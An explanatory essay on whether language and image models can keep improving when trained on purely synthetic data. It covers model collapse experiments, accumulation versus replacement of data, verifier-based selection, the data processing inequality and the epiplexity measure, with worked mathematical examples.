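# Training AI on purely synthetic data: whether ability still improves, and what follows when the training score stops matching human preference

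## The question, and the parts of a training loop that uses synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data produced by a model or a program rather than recorded from people or the world. Developers of large language models now rely on it heavily. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, describes models that write new prompts, answer them, grade the answers and filter the results. Public synthetic datasets have grown about a thousandfold, from some 10 million tokens (word pieces) in Alpaca in 2023 to some 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 in 2025. People still write the benchmarks and the ground-truth labels, and Lambert says the leading laboratories regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

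People disagree about what happens as the human share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Some think a model can keep improving as long as it has a score to raise. Others think the score will eventually stop matching what people want, after which a higher score no longer means a better model. Some of the disagreement arises because both sides tend to use "score", "synthetic" and "improve" loosely.

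### Scores and hill-climbing

Hill-climbing means improving a system by small steps and keeping each step only if it raises a score. The score is the fitness function, a term from evolutionary computing. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, published a plain example in March 2026. He gave an AI agent a short program that trains a small language model. The agent changed something in the program, ran it for about five minutes and measured the new model's error on text that the training had not used. If the error fell, the agent kept the change, and otherwise it went back, as VentureBeat reported. One overnight run of 126 experiments brought the error down from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. (Lower is better here, so the hill is upside down, which makes no difference to the method.)

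Bits per byte is a way of expressing likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to a text or image. If a model given "The cat sat on the" assigns "mat" a probability of one half, its loss on that word is one bit, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of one half. At a probability of one eighth, the loss would be three bits. Next-token prediction trains a language model by lowering this loss at each successive token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so lowering the total loss is the same as raising the likelihood. The gain in Karpathy's run was 0.0282 bits per byte, or about 28 bits over a passage of 1,000 bytes. The improved model therefore gives a typical passage of that length a probability about 300 million times higher.

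A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for a goal that is impossible or impractical to measure directly. Karpathy's small model stood in for larger ones, since training a toy model faster is of little use in itself. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that about 700 experiments over two days yielded 20 changes worth keeping, which also made a larger, though still fairly small, model train 11% faster. Karpathy concluded that agents can optimise "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". He was talking about research on training code, where AI agents now improve scores quickly. Anthropic (2026) reports that its automated alignment researchers on average beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers after six hours of hill-climbing. Synthetic data raises the same hope, but here researchers vary the data the model learns from.

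### Generator, selector, update

A training loop on synthetic data has three parts. A generator produces candidate data. A selector keeps some candidates and drops others, or gives some more weight. An update then changes the model's parameters so that the kept data become more probable, and the new model can generate the next round of data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly and adds two stages, one that refines answers at the time of use and one that evaluates the system throughout. This literature uses "self" loosely. Yang and colleagues allow teacher models, outside checkers and reward models (models that learn from human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer), as long as the loop runs without people once it has started.

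Selectors vary widely. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among its examples STaR, a 2022 method that keeps a chain of reasoning if its final answer is correct, and Constitutional AI, which filters by written principles. Other methods keep the answer on which most samples agree, or use the model as its own judge. A person can also be the selector. Someone who generates four pictures and posts the best one adds a little information that was not in the generator, less than two bits according to *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay on illustration.

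The effect of a selector is easy to write down. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and let a(x,y) be 1 if the selector accepts that output and 0 if it does not. The kept data then follow the distribution

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · a(x,y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the share of outputs that the selector accepts. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use this form for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the update is ordinary next-token prediction on whatever passed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards merges selection and update: each output counts in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, so that poor outputs become less probable outright. In either case the selector works on what the generator offers. An answer with no chance of appearing cannot be selected into existence, and anything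 new has to come from the way the update generalises.

Suppose a model answers some class of question correctly 30% of the time. Another 63% of its answers are wrong in ways that the selector catches, and 7% are wrong in ways that it always misses. If the new model reproduces the kept data exactly, then after one round 30 of every 37 answers are correct, or 81%. Further rounds leave the figure at 81%, because the selector now accepts everything. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) makes the general point that the training signal depends on the verifier (the procedure, model or person that accepts or rejects outputs) and never on the truth, so the loop removes only the errors that the verifier detects.

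### Four kinds of "purely synthetic" data

Li and colleagues count training data as synthetic if an automated pipeline produced them, even if the prompts and final answers came from a real dataset. The definition is sensible, but it covers cases with very different prospects.

| Kind of data | What selects it | What enters from outside the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own output, unselected | Nothing | Nothing | A model that trains on its own raw samples, round after round |
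| The model's own output, selected by an outside signal | A checker, a test or a person | The verdicts of that signal | Solutions that pass because the final answer is correct |
| Text by another model that learned from people | Often a quality filter, sometimes nothing | What the other model learned from human data | 52,000 examples from GPT-3.5 as training data for LLaMA 7B |
| Data from a program with no human content | The rules or search inside the program | The rules, and the results of computation | Games played by Stockfish, a chess engine |

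Most warnings about model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity over generations, concern raw output that goes straight back into the model. *Position* (2025) documents conflicting definitions of the term. Li and colleagues call such a loop closed and argue that it cannot learn more about the task. They base this on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. Companies seldom train this way. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* (2024) noted that the best-known collapse experiment discarded the human data and did not check the output, whereas developers mixed synthetic data with human data and filtered it.

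Text from a teacher model is synthetic only in a limited sense. A student trained only on GPT-3.5's answers may never see a sentence written by a person, but most of what it learns still came indirectly from people. By contrast, the essayist Gwern points out in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025) that chess transcripts from an engine contain nothing that the rules of chess do not already imply. The student gains the results of computation that the engine has already done. Some systems fit more than one row. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned from its own games, and the rules of the game determined who had won.

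### Three meanings of "improves"

In one sense, a model improves when its loss falls on the data in its own training loop. This is easy to achieve, because a model that always writes the same sentence predicts its own output perfectly and has a loss of zero.

A higher score from the selector is different from an improvement in ability, and is only weak evidence of one. In the worked example, the acceptance rate rises from 37% to 100% in a single round, though almost one in five answers is still wrong. The score can also change while the outputs stay the same. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts, with no fixed standard to correct it, and had it assess the same set of answers each time. Its acceptance rate fell every round until it rejected nearly all of them.

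Better results count as a capability gain only on a test outside the loop, meaning one that the loop did not optimise. Karpathy's agent measured error on text that was outside the training data, but it used that error to choose its changes several hundred times, so the text was inside the loop. The speed-up on a larger model is better evidence of a capability gain.

### The 2022 dispute over a polluted web

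The debate over training on synthetic data began with image generators. By September 2022, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 was making two million images a day. Developers collect much of their training material from the web, and critics feared that generated images would get into it and make later models worse. Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022) tested this in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* They replaced some or all of ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, with images from the generator Stable Diffusion, then trained image classifiers on the results. ResNet-50, a common network, classified 75.7% of real test photographs correctly when trained only on real ones. Its accuracy fell to 72.6% with 40% generated images, 65.3% with 80%, and 15.7% with only generated images. Training on real web pictures gathered under the same category names gave 61.3%, so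 the change of source explains only part of the drop.

Hataya and colleagues also trained an image generator on such mixtures. As the share of generated images rose from 0% to 100%, precision, roughly the proportion of the new model's images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.67 to 0.83. But recall, roughly the proportion of the variety in real images that the model covers, fell from 0.64 to 0.36.

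Gwern had already answered the critics in May 2022, arguing in *Model Collapse Won't Happen* that recognising a good sample is easier than making one. When people share good images and mock bad ones, they sort them, and later models learn from the sorting. Even a post that mocks a mangled hand labels it as a mistake. Gwern argues that the random errors that remain cancel out, because neural networks tolerate a great deal of noise as long as some of the data are sound. The arithmetic above supports this. If the selector misses one wrong answer in ten at random, independently in each round, the share of correct answers rises from 81% to 98% and then to 99.8%. Consistent errors do not cancel out, but Gwern expects models to learn them as a style, as they learn Dalí's melting watches without learning that all watches melt.

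Hataya and colleagues replaced real images with generated ones at random, without selecting the better ones, so their experiment does not test the argument from selection. The argument about style is more vulnerable, because a model can learn that mangled hands belong to DALL·E 2 only if its data also contain ordinary hands and some cue that distinguishes the two. Gwern assumes a web full of real pictures, and the 2025 essay dismisses the collapse results by arguing that nobody throws out all the real data. That is a good reply to the fear that generated data will pollute training sets, but a much weaker one when no real data remain. Even then, consistent faults do not necessarily grow. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* tested models trained repeatedly on their own outputs and found that safety-relevant traits usually faded or stayed level and rarely grew stronger.

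### The two arguments as premises

The argument that improvement can continue runs as follows.

- A1. A model's outputs vary, and some are better than its typical output.
- A2. A score can pick out the better ones, or the better of two models, without new human text.
- A3. Training on what scores well raises the score of the next model, and the step bears repeating.
- A4. A higher score brings greater ability on tasks outside the loop.
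- Conclusion: a model can keep gaining ability on purely synthetic data as long as there is a score to climb.

Against it stands this argument.

- C1. The loop responds to the score alone, so a quality that the score does not register has no influence on what survives.
- C2. For most of what people want from a model, the available score is a proxy, and it is wrong somewhere.
- C3. The highest-scoring outputs include those whose score overstates their worth, and repeated selection raises their share.
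- C4. People's preferences change, partly in response to what models produce, while the score may stay as it was.
- Conclusion: past some point a rising score no longer means a better model.

Someone who accepts C1 to C4 can also accept A1, A2 for many tasks, and nearly all of A3. The conflict is with A4, and it is only partial, because A4 is about ability and the counterargument is about what people want. A model might prove harder theorems each year while writing prose that readers like less. A rising training score can therefore mislead in two ways. Results on outside tests may stall, or they may keep rising while human approval falls.

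## Training a model on its own unselected output

In the simplest loop on synthetic data, a model generates text or images, the next model trains on all of them, and the cycle repeats. Premise A2, that a score can pick out the better outputs, has no role because the loop keeps every output. The only score left is likelihood, and a short calculation shows why a model cannot increase it by training on its own samples.

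### Why likelihood gives no direction

Let p_θ(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to output y. Training on y moves θ along the gradient of log p_θ(y), the direction in which the log-likelihood of y rises fastest. If each output counts as often as the model produces it, the average gradient is

Σ p_θ(y) · ∇log p_θ(y) = Σ p_θ(y) · ∇p_θ(y) / p_θ(y) = Σ ∇p_θ(y) = ∇ Σ p_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0.

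The first step uses the derivative of a logarithm. The last holds because probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters θ are. Making one output more probable makes others less probable, and their contributions to the gradient cancel when outputs occur at exactly the model's own rates. Taking the gradient outside the sum requires a smooth model whose set of possible outputs does not depend on θ. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) lists both among the standard conditions for analysing maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. Neural networks usually meet the second condition because the function that produces their probabilities never outputs exactly zero.

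The gradient is zero because the model is already the best possible fit to its own output. Any other model gives that output a lower average log-likelihood. The shortfall is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. With unlimited samples, the update would therefore leave the model unchanged.

Real samples are finite, so the gradient differs slightly from zero, in a random direction. Take a model of a coin that gives heads a probability of 60%. It generates 100 tosses, 57 of them heads, and the next model sets the probability to 57%. The third model learns only from the second model's tosses, so nothing pulls it back towards 60%. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that such a process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its present value. A bounded martingale eventually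 settles, and this one can settle only where no randomness remains, at always heads or always tails. Starting from 60%, it ends at always heads with a probability of 60%.

### A shrinking bell curve

The same thing happens to a normal distribution, with a complication. Suppose each generation draws n numbers from the current distribution and fits a new mean and variance by maximum likelihood. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the distances come out a little short. In expectation, the squared distances from the true mean add up to nσ², and measuring from the sample mean removes σ² of that. Hence

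E[new variance] = (1 − 1/n) · σ².

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so 100 generations keep an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A typical run keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because the distribution happens to widen in a few runs.

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the bias in the variance estimate. The expected variance then stays at 100% of the original, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% after 100 generations. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability one even with the unbiased formula. A biased estimate only speeds up the loss, as *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) also reports.

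Meanwhile the training score improves. A narrow distribution is easier to predict than a wide one, so each model tends to give its own data a higher likelihood than the previous model gave to its data. In the example with n = 100, the loss falls by about 1.5 bits per number over 100 generations. No update was designed to produce this gain, and the model gets worse at describing the original data as the score improves.

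Rare items disappear from the data long before all variety is lost. *Position*, by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, considers a model that copies the frequencies in its data. The number of generations until only one outcome survives grows with the sample size times the entropy (the variety) of the original data. For a web-sized corpus, that would be trillions of generations. But an item that appears once in a large dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next dataset of the same size, and a model that copies frequencies can never bring it back.

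### Language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. The fine-tuned model then took each block of 64 tokens in the training set and generated the next 64. They trained the next generation on the resulting text, which was as long as the original dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations in five separate runs.

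When the researchers kept none of the original text, the models lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original at each generation, the damage was minor. Later generations produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Much of the output was repetitive, but when the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity roughly doubled.

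The experiment by Shumailov and colleagues is weaker evidence about pure sampling than its fame suggests. The model generated continuations by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step, so the data favoured probable text. This acts like selection, which the zero-gradient result does not cover. On the other hand, every generation began from a pre-trained model and continued passages of real Wikipedia text, and both tied the loop to human writing. Shumailov and colleagues expected generated data to produce very small gradients.

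Besides finite samples, they name two sources of error that more samples would not remove. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, or the training procedure may favour some solutions over others.

### Image models, and the price of picking the typical

Alemohammad and colleagues trained their image models from scratch in each generation. One series used StyleGAN2, which generates faces, and started from 70,000 photographs. The other used a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, and started from 60,000 handwritten digits. From the second generation on, each model in the main experiment trained only on its predecessor's images. Quality (precision) and variety (recall) both fell. By the tenth generation the digits were illegible. On the faces, a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger in each generation,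 possibly because of the network's design. Consistent faults can therefore grow, even though most of the traits studied in *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* did not.

People who generate images usually adjust a setting to get more typical pictures, which look better. Alemohammad and colleagues call this setting λ, where 1 is plain sampling and lower values keep the output closer to the most typical. With λ at 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose and recall fell faster than with plain sampling. The digits stayed legible, but after ten generations the model produced only one version of each.

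In the bell curve example, λ multiplies the variance of the samples, so at λ = 0.9 only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the variance remains after ten generations, even if every fit is perfect. Sampling error alone, with 100 samples per generation, would take about a hundred generations on average to reduce the variance as much as this mild bias toward typical samples does in ten. Someone judging the pictures one by one would see only the improvement, because the loss of variety doesn't show in a single picture.

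StyleGAN2 does not train on likelihood, so these results do not directly test the derivation above. Alemohammad and colleagues also trained normalizing flows, which can compute the exact likelihood of their outputs, on points from a curved two-dimensional distribution. After 16 generations, the flows had lost part of the distribution's tails under plain sampling and more under biased sampling.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

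Those experiments mostly threw out the previous data at each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested keeping the old data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of children's stories, and either replaced the previous dataset with each model's stories or added those stories to the originals and all earlier generations. The losses below are on the original kind of story, and lower is better.

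| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing | Fourth, replacing with equally large datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| The same on a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| The same fifth, read three times | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | not run |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

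Replacing the old data did harm in every case, and the first model's loss had reached 2.91 by the tenth generation. Accumulating data also makes the dataset larger, so the last column shows results for larger datasets of purely synthetic stories. The larger size slowed the decline but did not stop it, which means the protection came from keeping the old data.

The theory behind this uses linear regression, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Call the error of the first model, trained on real data, one unit. If each generation replaces the data, every refit adds another unit, and after n generations the error is n. If data accumulate, generation i supplies only a fraction 1/i of the training set, and its noise enters the squared error as 1/i². The total is

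1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

After 100 generations, the error is therefore 100 units if new data replaces the old and 1.63 units if it accumulates. If the dataset grows but all of it comes from the latest model, the error is about 5.2 units and keeps rising slowly.

A bound of 1.64 is still worse than 1. In the regression, every accumulating generation predicts less well than the first model did from real data alone. The language models seem to contradict this, since their loss fell from 1.82 to 1.74. But they read their data only once, so the first model had not finished learning. The rows with a fifth of the stories point to the explanation. Adding three generations of synthetic stories lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, whereas reading the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99. Extra training would account for most or all of the gain. Nor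 was accumulation a complete cure elsewhere. In image models trained on faces, the error still crept up, and details such as glasses disappeared from the output. (TinyStories is itself the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" here only means "original".)

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in the settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used. They proved that for a bell curve whose data accumulate by n samples per generation, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) times its original value. With n = 100 that is 98.4%, whereas the variance eventually falls to zero in a typical run that replaces the data each generation. They found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, of up to 27 billion parameters, on answers to instructions. They also tried a fixed budget, in which each model trains on a random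 subset of all the data accumulated so far. The losses were between those of the other two methods and usually levelled off.

Kazdan and colleagues then varied the mix of real and synthetic data. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand synthetic ones lowered the loss of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on real data. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it. Some datasets of purely real examples beat mixtures that contained ten times as many real ones. A little synthetic data can fill gaps between sparse real examples, but this benefit is soon exhausted and depends on having some real examples.

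### One word for several failures

*Position* sorted 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three define it as a rise in loss on real data, whether any rise, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance vanishes, its separate clusters merge or disappear, its rare cases drop out, or it produces things that the real data never contained. The last concerns scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as the amount of data grows. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* noted at the end of 2025 that the field still had no general definition.

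Researchers have read the same graph in opposite ways because they define failure differently. Alemohammad and colleagues ran an experiment in which they kept all the real face images in the training set and added every generation's output. The distance between real and generated images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted any growing distance from the real data as failure, so they took this as evidence that fixed real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit, so they took the same result as support for accumulating data in this way.

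For a bell curve repeatedly fitted to its own samples, Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance between the original distribution and its successors grows without limit. *Position* points out that this growth comes from the drifting mean, not the vanishing tails, and that it depends on dividing by n − 1 when estimating the variance. Dividing by n instead shrinks the expected steps fast enough that the mean's expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance. Whether the loop collapses, in the sense of unlimited error, therefore depends on the formula, but its variety disappears with either one.

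*Position* also disputes describing the result of the language-model experiment as model collapse. In the 2023 version, perplexity rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer, who also worked on both accumulation papers, forecasts that the losses of models trained on mixed web data will not grow without limit, but that these models will lose some rare material and their scaling laws may change. This forecast seems fair for mixed data, but it offers little reassurance about purely synthetic data, because the favourable results all rely on keeping original data in the training pool.

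The definition based on a change in scaling laws bears most directly on whether ability can keep improving. Dohmatob and colleagues, as summarised by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, consider synthetic text that lacks the rare events found in real text. Enough real data can make up for the loss, but no quantity of synthetic data alone restores the original scaling law. For example, if 1% of test questions concern facts that never appear in the generated text, training a model on ten times as much of that text still won't teach it those facts. Alemohammad and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulated bell curves with 10% fresh real data in each generation. When λ was even slightly below 1, larger datasets soon stopped helping.

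### How little real data prevents collapse

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* presented work by Jangjoo and colleagues, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, as showing that a single outside data point prevents collapse. The result covers exponential families, a class of fairly simple distributions that includes the coin toss and the bell curve. In these families, a model fitted by maximum likelihood to purely self-generated data always collapses, and on average variety falls faster in models with more parameters. Adding one real data point in every generation can prevent this, even among an almost unlimited number of self-generated points. One point among a million makes no difference in ordinary statistics, but it matters in a loop because the sampling errors of a large synthetic dataset are random in direction, while the real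 point moves the estimate towards the truth every time.

Preventing collapse is a low bar, however. Jangjoo and colleagues show that the parameters θ never settle on the truth, but go on wandering around it, and spend time at each value in proportion to

exp(−2m · KL(q‖p_θ)),

where q is the true distribution and m is the number of real points per generation. Apply this to a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. With m = 1, the fitted mean typically strays from the true one by 1/√2, or about 0.71. A single fit to 100 real numbers has a typical error of 0.1. The loop would need about 50 new real numbers in each generation to do as well as that one fit.

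A prior, which is a preference among parameter values set before training, can also prevent collapse. Regularisation, a routine part of training neural networks, often amounts to a prior. Without outside data, though, the long-run distribution of the parameters depends only on the prior, so everything learned from the original data is lost. For the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, the prior that Jangjoo and colleagues tried did not prevent collapse, but one outside data point did. They caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes.

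Barzilai and Shamir study accumulation when no new real data arrive. Under standard conditions on smoothness and on how clearly the data distinguish one parameter value from another, they show that every generation stays close to the truth, even as the share of real data falls towards zero. The sample per generation needs to grow only very slowly with the number of generations. But they also construct families of distributions where the first fit is excellent and the second has a substantial chance of failing, even though all the original data are kept. They think that neural networks roughly satisfy their conditions. The condition on parameters looks the most doubtful, since many parameter settings of a large network can produce the same outputs.

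A loop that discards its old data can still avoid decline if the sample size, n, grows fast enough from one generation to the next. Each refit adds an error of about 1/n, and the sum of these errors stays finite only if n grows faster than linearly with the generation number. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example with a biased estimate in which n must grow faster than the square of the generation number. Other remedies use something from outside the loop, such as a verifier that filters the samples. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) reports a training method that prevents the decline in a loop that keeps its real data, with no other outside knowledge.

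Synthetic data can come from outside a training loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. A model in such a network collapses if any path leads to it from a model that has no stable source of data. A model can therefore train on synthetic data alone without collapsing if the model that produced the data learns only from stable sources. Training on synthetic data still reduces accuracy. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, note from earlier work that an estimate from synthetic data has twice the variance of the estimate from the underlying real data when the two samples are equally large. Adding more synthetic data lowers the variance towards that of the original estimate, but not below it.

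## Where new ability can come from when no human data enters

A general theorem, the data processing inequality, seems to limit what any kind of training on synthetic data can achieve.

### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be what a model should learn, such as which answers to a set of questions are correct. Let D be the training data and Z the trained model. If the training process has no access to X except through D, then

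I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

The proof adds up the information that D and Z jointly hold about X, in two different orders:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z).

The term I(X;Z|D) is the information about X that the model could add for someone who already had the data. It is zero because training had no access to X except through the data. Therefore I(X;Z) equals I(X;D) minus I(X;D|Z). Since I(X;D|Z) is never negative, the model can't contain more information about X than the data does.

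For example, let X be the result of a fair coin toss, D a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time, and Z a copy of the report that differs from it 10% of the time. The report holds 0.53 bits of information about the toss. The copy is wrong about the toss 18% of the time and holds 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would hold 0.53 bits, and no copy could hold more. Randomness in training, such as the initial weights or the order of the examples, does not help because it has no connection with X.

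Li and colleagues apply the inequality to each round of a loop in which a model trains on its own output. Each new model has access to X only through the previous one, so its information about X cannot increase. They conclude that performance gets worse in practice, because finite samples and imperfect training lose some information each round. This conclusion also assumes that the model already makes full use of the information it has. A person who knows the rules of arithmetic, for example, has all the information needed to multiply two ten-digit numbers but can't do it at a glance.

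### What an outside signal can add

The inequality no longer caps the loop in this way if something else with access to X influences the training. Call this signal S. It could be a proof checker, a set of software tests or a person's choice. Li and colleagues treat the old model and the signal as a single source and apply the same theorem to the pair, which gives

I(X;Z_new) ≤ I(X;Z_old) + I(X;S|Z_old).

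The last term is the information about X that the signal contains beyond what the model already has, and no round can add more than this.

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when yes and no are equally likely. If 99% or only 1% of a model's answers pass, the average verdict carries at most 0.08 bits. So a checker can provide the least information on problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails.

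Li and colleagues also argue that a coarse signal can be more efficient than a detailed one. Suppose a theorem has 1,024 equally acceptable proofs. A checker that accepts all of them rewards only correctness, whereas training on a single reference proof also requires the model to learn which proof its teacher chose. That choice adds up to 10 bits of information unrelated to correctness.

They consider it essential that the signal stay fixed while the model changes. The judge that drifted until it rejected nearly everything did not meet this condition. But a fixed signal may contain no new information. If the judge is a frozen copy of the first model, it can restore what later models have forgotten, but the inequality means the loop can never hold more information about X than that first model did. Li and colleagues describe their account as mainly qualitative. It gives an upper bound on each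 round's gain but does not predict how many samples a gain will take.

### Picking one sample out of 1,024

Picking the best of 1,024 samples adds at most 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no answers can identify any one of 1,024 items. The amount is lower whenever the choice is partly predictable. Gwern's *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* uses this example and puts the figure at less than 10 bits.

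A picker that chooses one of a model's 1,024 attempts at a problem adds at most ten bits of information, since the model wrote all the solutions. Those ten bits can still have a large effect. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. With a perfect picker and perfect learning from the picks, the success rate on such problems could rise from 0.1% to 64%.

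Now suppose a program does the picking, and its verdicts follow from facts the model already contains. For example, it might check sums for a model that can state the rules of addition. Strictly speaking, the program adds no information, because a reasoner with unlimited time could work out every verdict from those facts. But the model's success rate rises as much as it would with a human picker.

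According to Gwern, the new ability comes from the computation the program adds. The data processing inequality concerns ideal reasoners that extract everything their data imply, which no real system can do. How much a real model learns from a dataset also depends on how much computation is used. For example, a model trained on the best of its own n samples learns to do in one attempt what previously took n attempts and picking the best one.

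### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this idea into a definition. Fix a limit T on computing time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset D (and generate similar data) within that limit, find the program P* that makes this total as small as possible:

length of P in bits + average of log₂ 1/P(D).

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the length of the data when encoded with the program's help, which equals the next-token prediction loss summed over the dataset. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, and it measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The data's time-bounded entropy is the value of the second term at P*, and it measures what still looks random to that learner.

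A long record of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program for predicting it is very short and only has to give each outcome a probability of one half. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. Text and computer code have more epiplexity, because a program has to contain many regularities to predict them well.

In classical information theory, a deterministic process cannot increase the information in its input, but it can when information is measured for an observer with limited computing time. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, even though it holds no more classical information than the seed. The added information is apparent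 randomness, so the string's epiplexity, which measures learnable structure, stays near zero. Their theorem about structure is much weaker. It shows, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which they call a very modest amount. The evidence that simple computations can produce a lot of learnable structure therefore comes from experiments.

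### Reading structure off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate the information each absorbs in training. The quick method uses the area between the loss curve and its final level as the estimate. Suppose the loss starts at 10 bits per token, falls steadily to 4 bits over the first million tokens and then stays there. The area is ½ × 6 × 1,000,000, or 3 million bits. If the same fall takes only 10,000 tokens, the area is 30,000 bits. Both models end with the same loss, but by this estimate the first absorbed a hundred times as much structure. On pure noise the loss never falls, so the area is zero.

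This method is only a heuristic. The more rigorous method trains a second network, the student, on text generated by the first, the teacher, and adds up the KL divergence between teacher and student at every step. The sum is the number of bits needed to reconstruct the student. The rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives an estimate several times lower, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

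### Three rules, three outcomes

The main experiment uses elementary cellular automata, the simplest kind. An automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and at every step each cell takes a new value that depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells. They trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict the final row from the starting row, and measured the information in 100 million tokens of final rows.

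Rules 15, 30 and 54 are programs of the same length that use the same amount of computation, but the networks learned very different amounts from their output. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the networks soon predicted almost perfectly, so its data had little epiplexity or entropy. Rule 30 is chaotic, and the loss did not fall, so its data had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the data had high epiplexity.

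In a further experiment with rule 54, run over 64 steps, some networks had to predict the final row directly, and others wrote out intermediate rows first. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning the moving patterns that the rule produces and what happens when they collide. Above a certain level of computing power, networks that wrote out 16 stages became better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had found the rule and could apply it. The networks with less computing power learned the rich structure in place of a calculation they could not carry out. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes the related point that the epiplexity of a market simulator's output can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code.

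A model can also learn a skill that the program that generated its data lacks. In another experiment, a program drew sequences of eight symbols using a random table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The network saw the table with some parts missing, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it had to use the parts it could see and estimate the rest from the sequence so far. It learned to do both, although the program never estimated anything.

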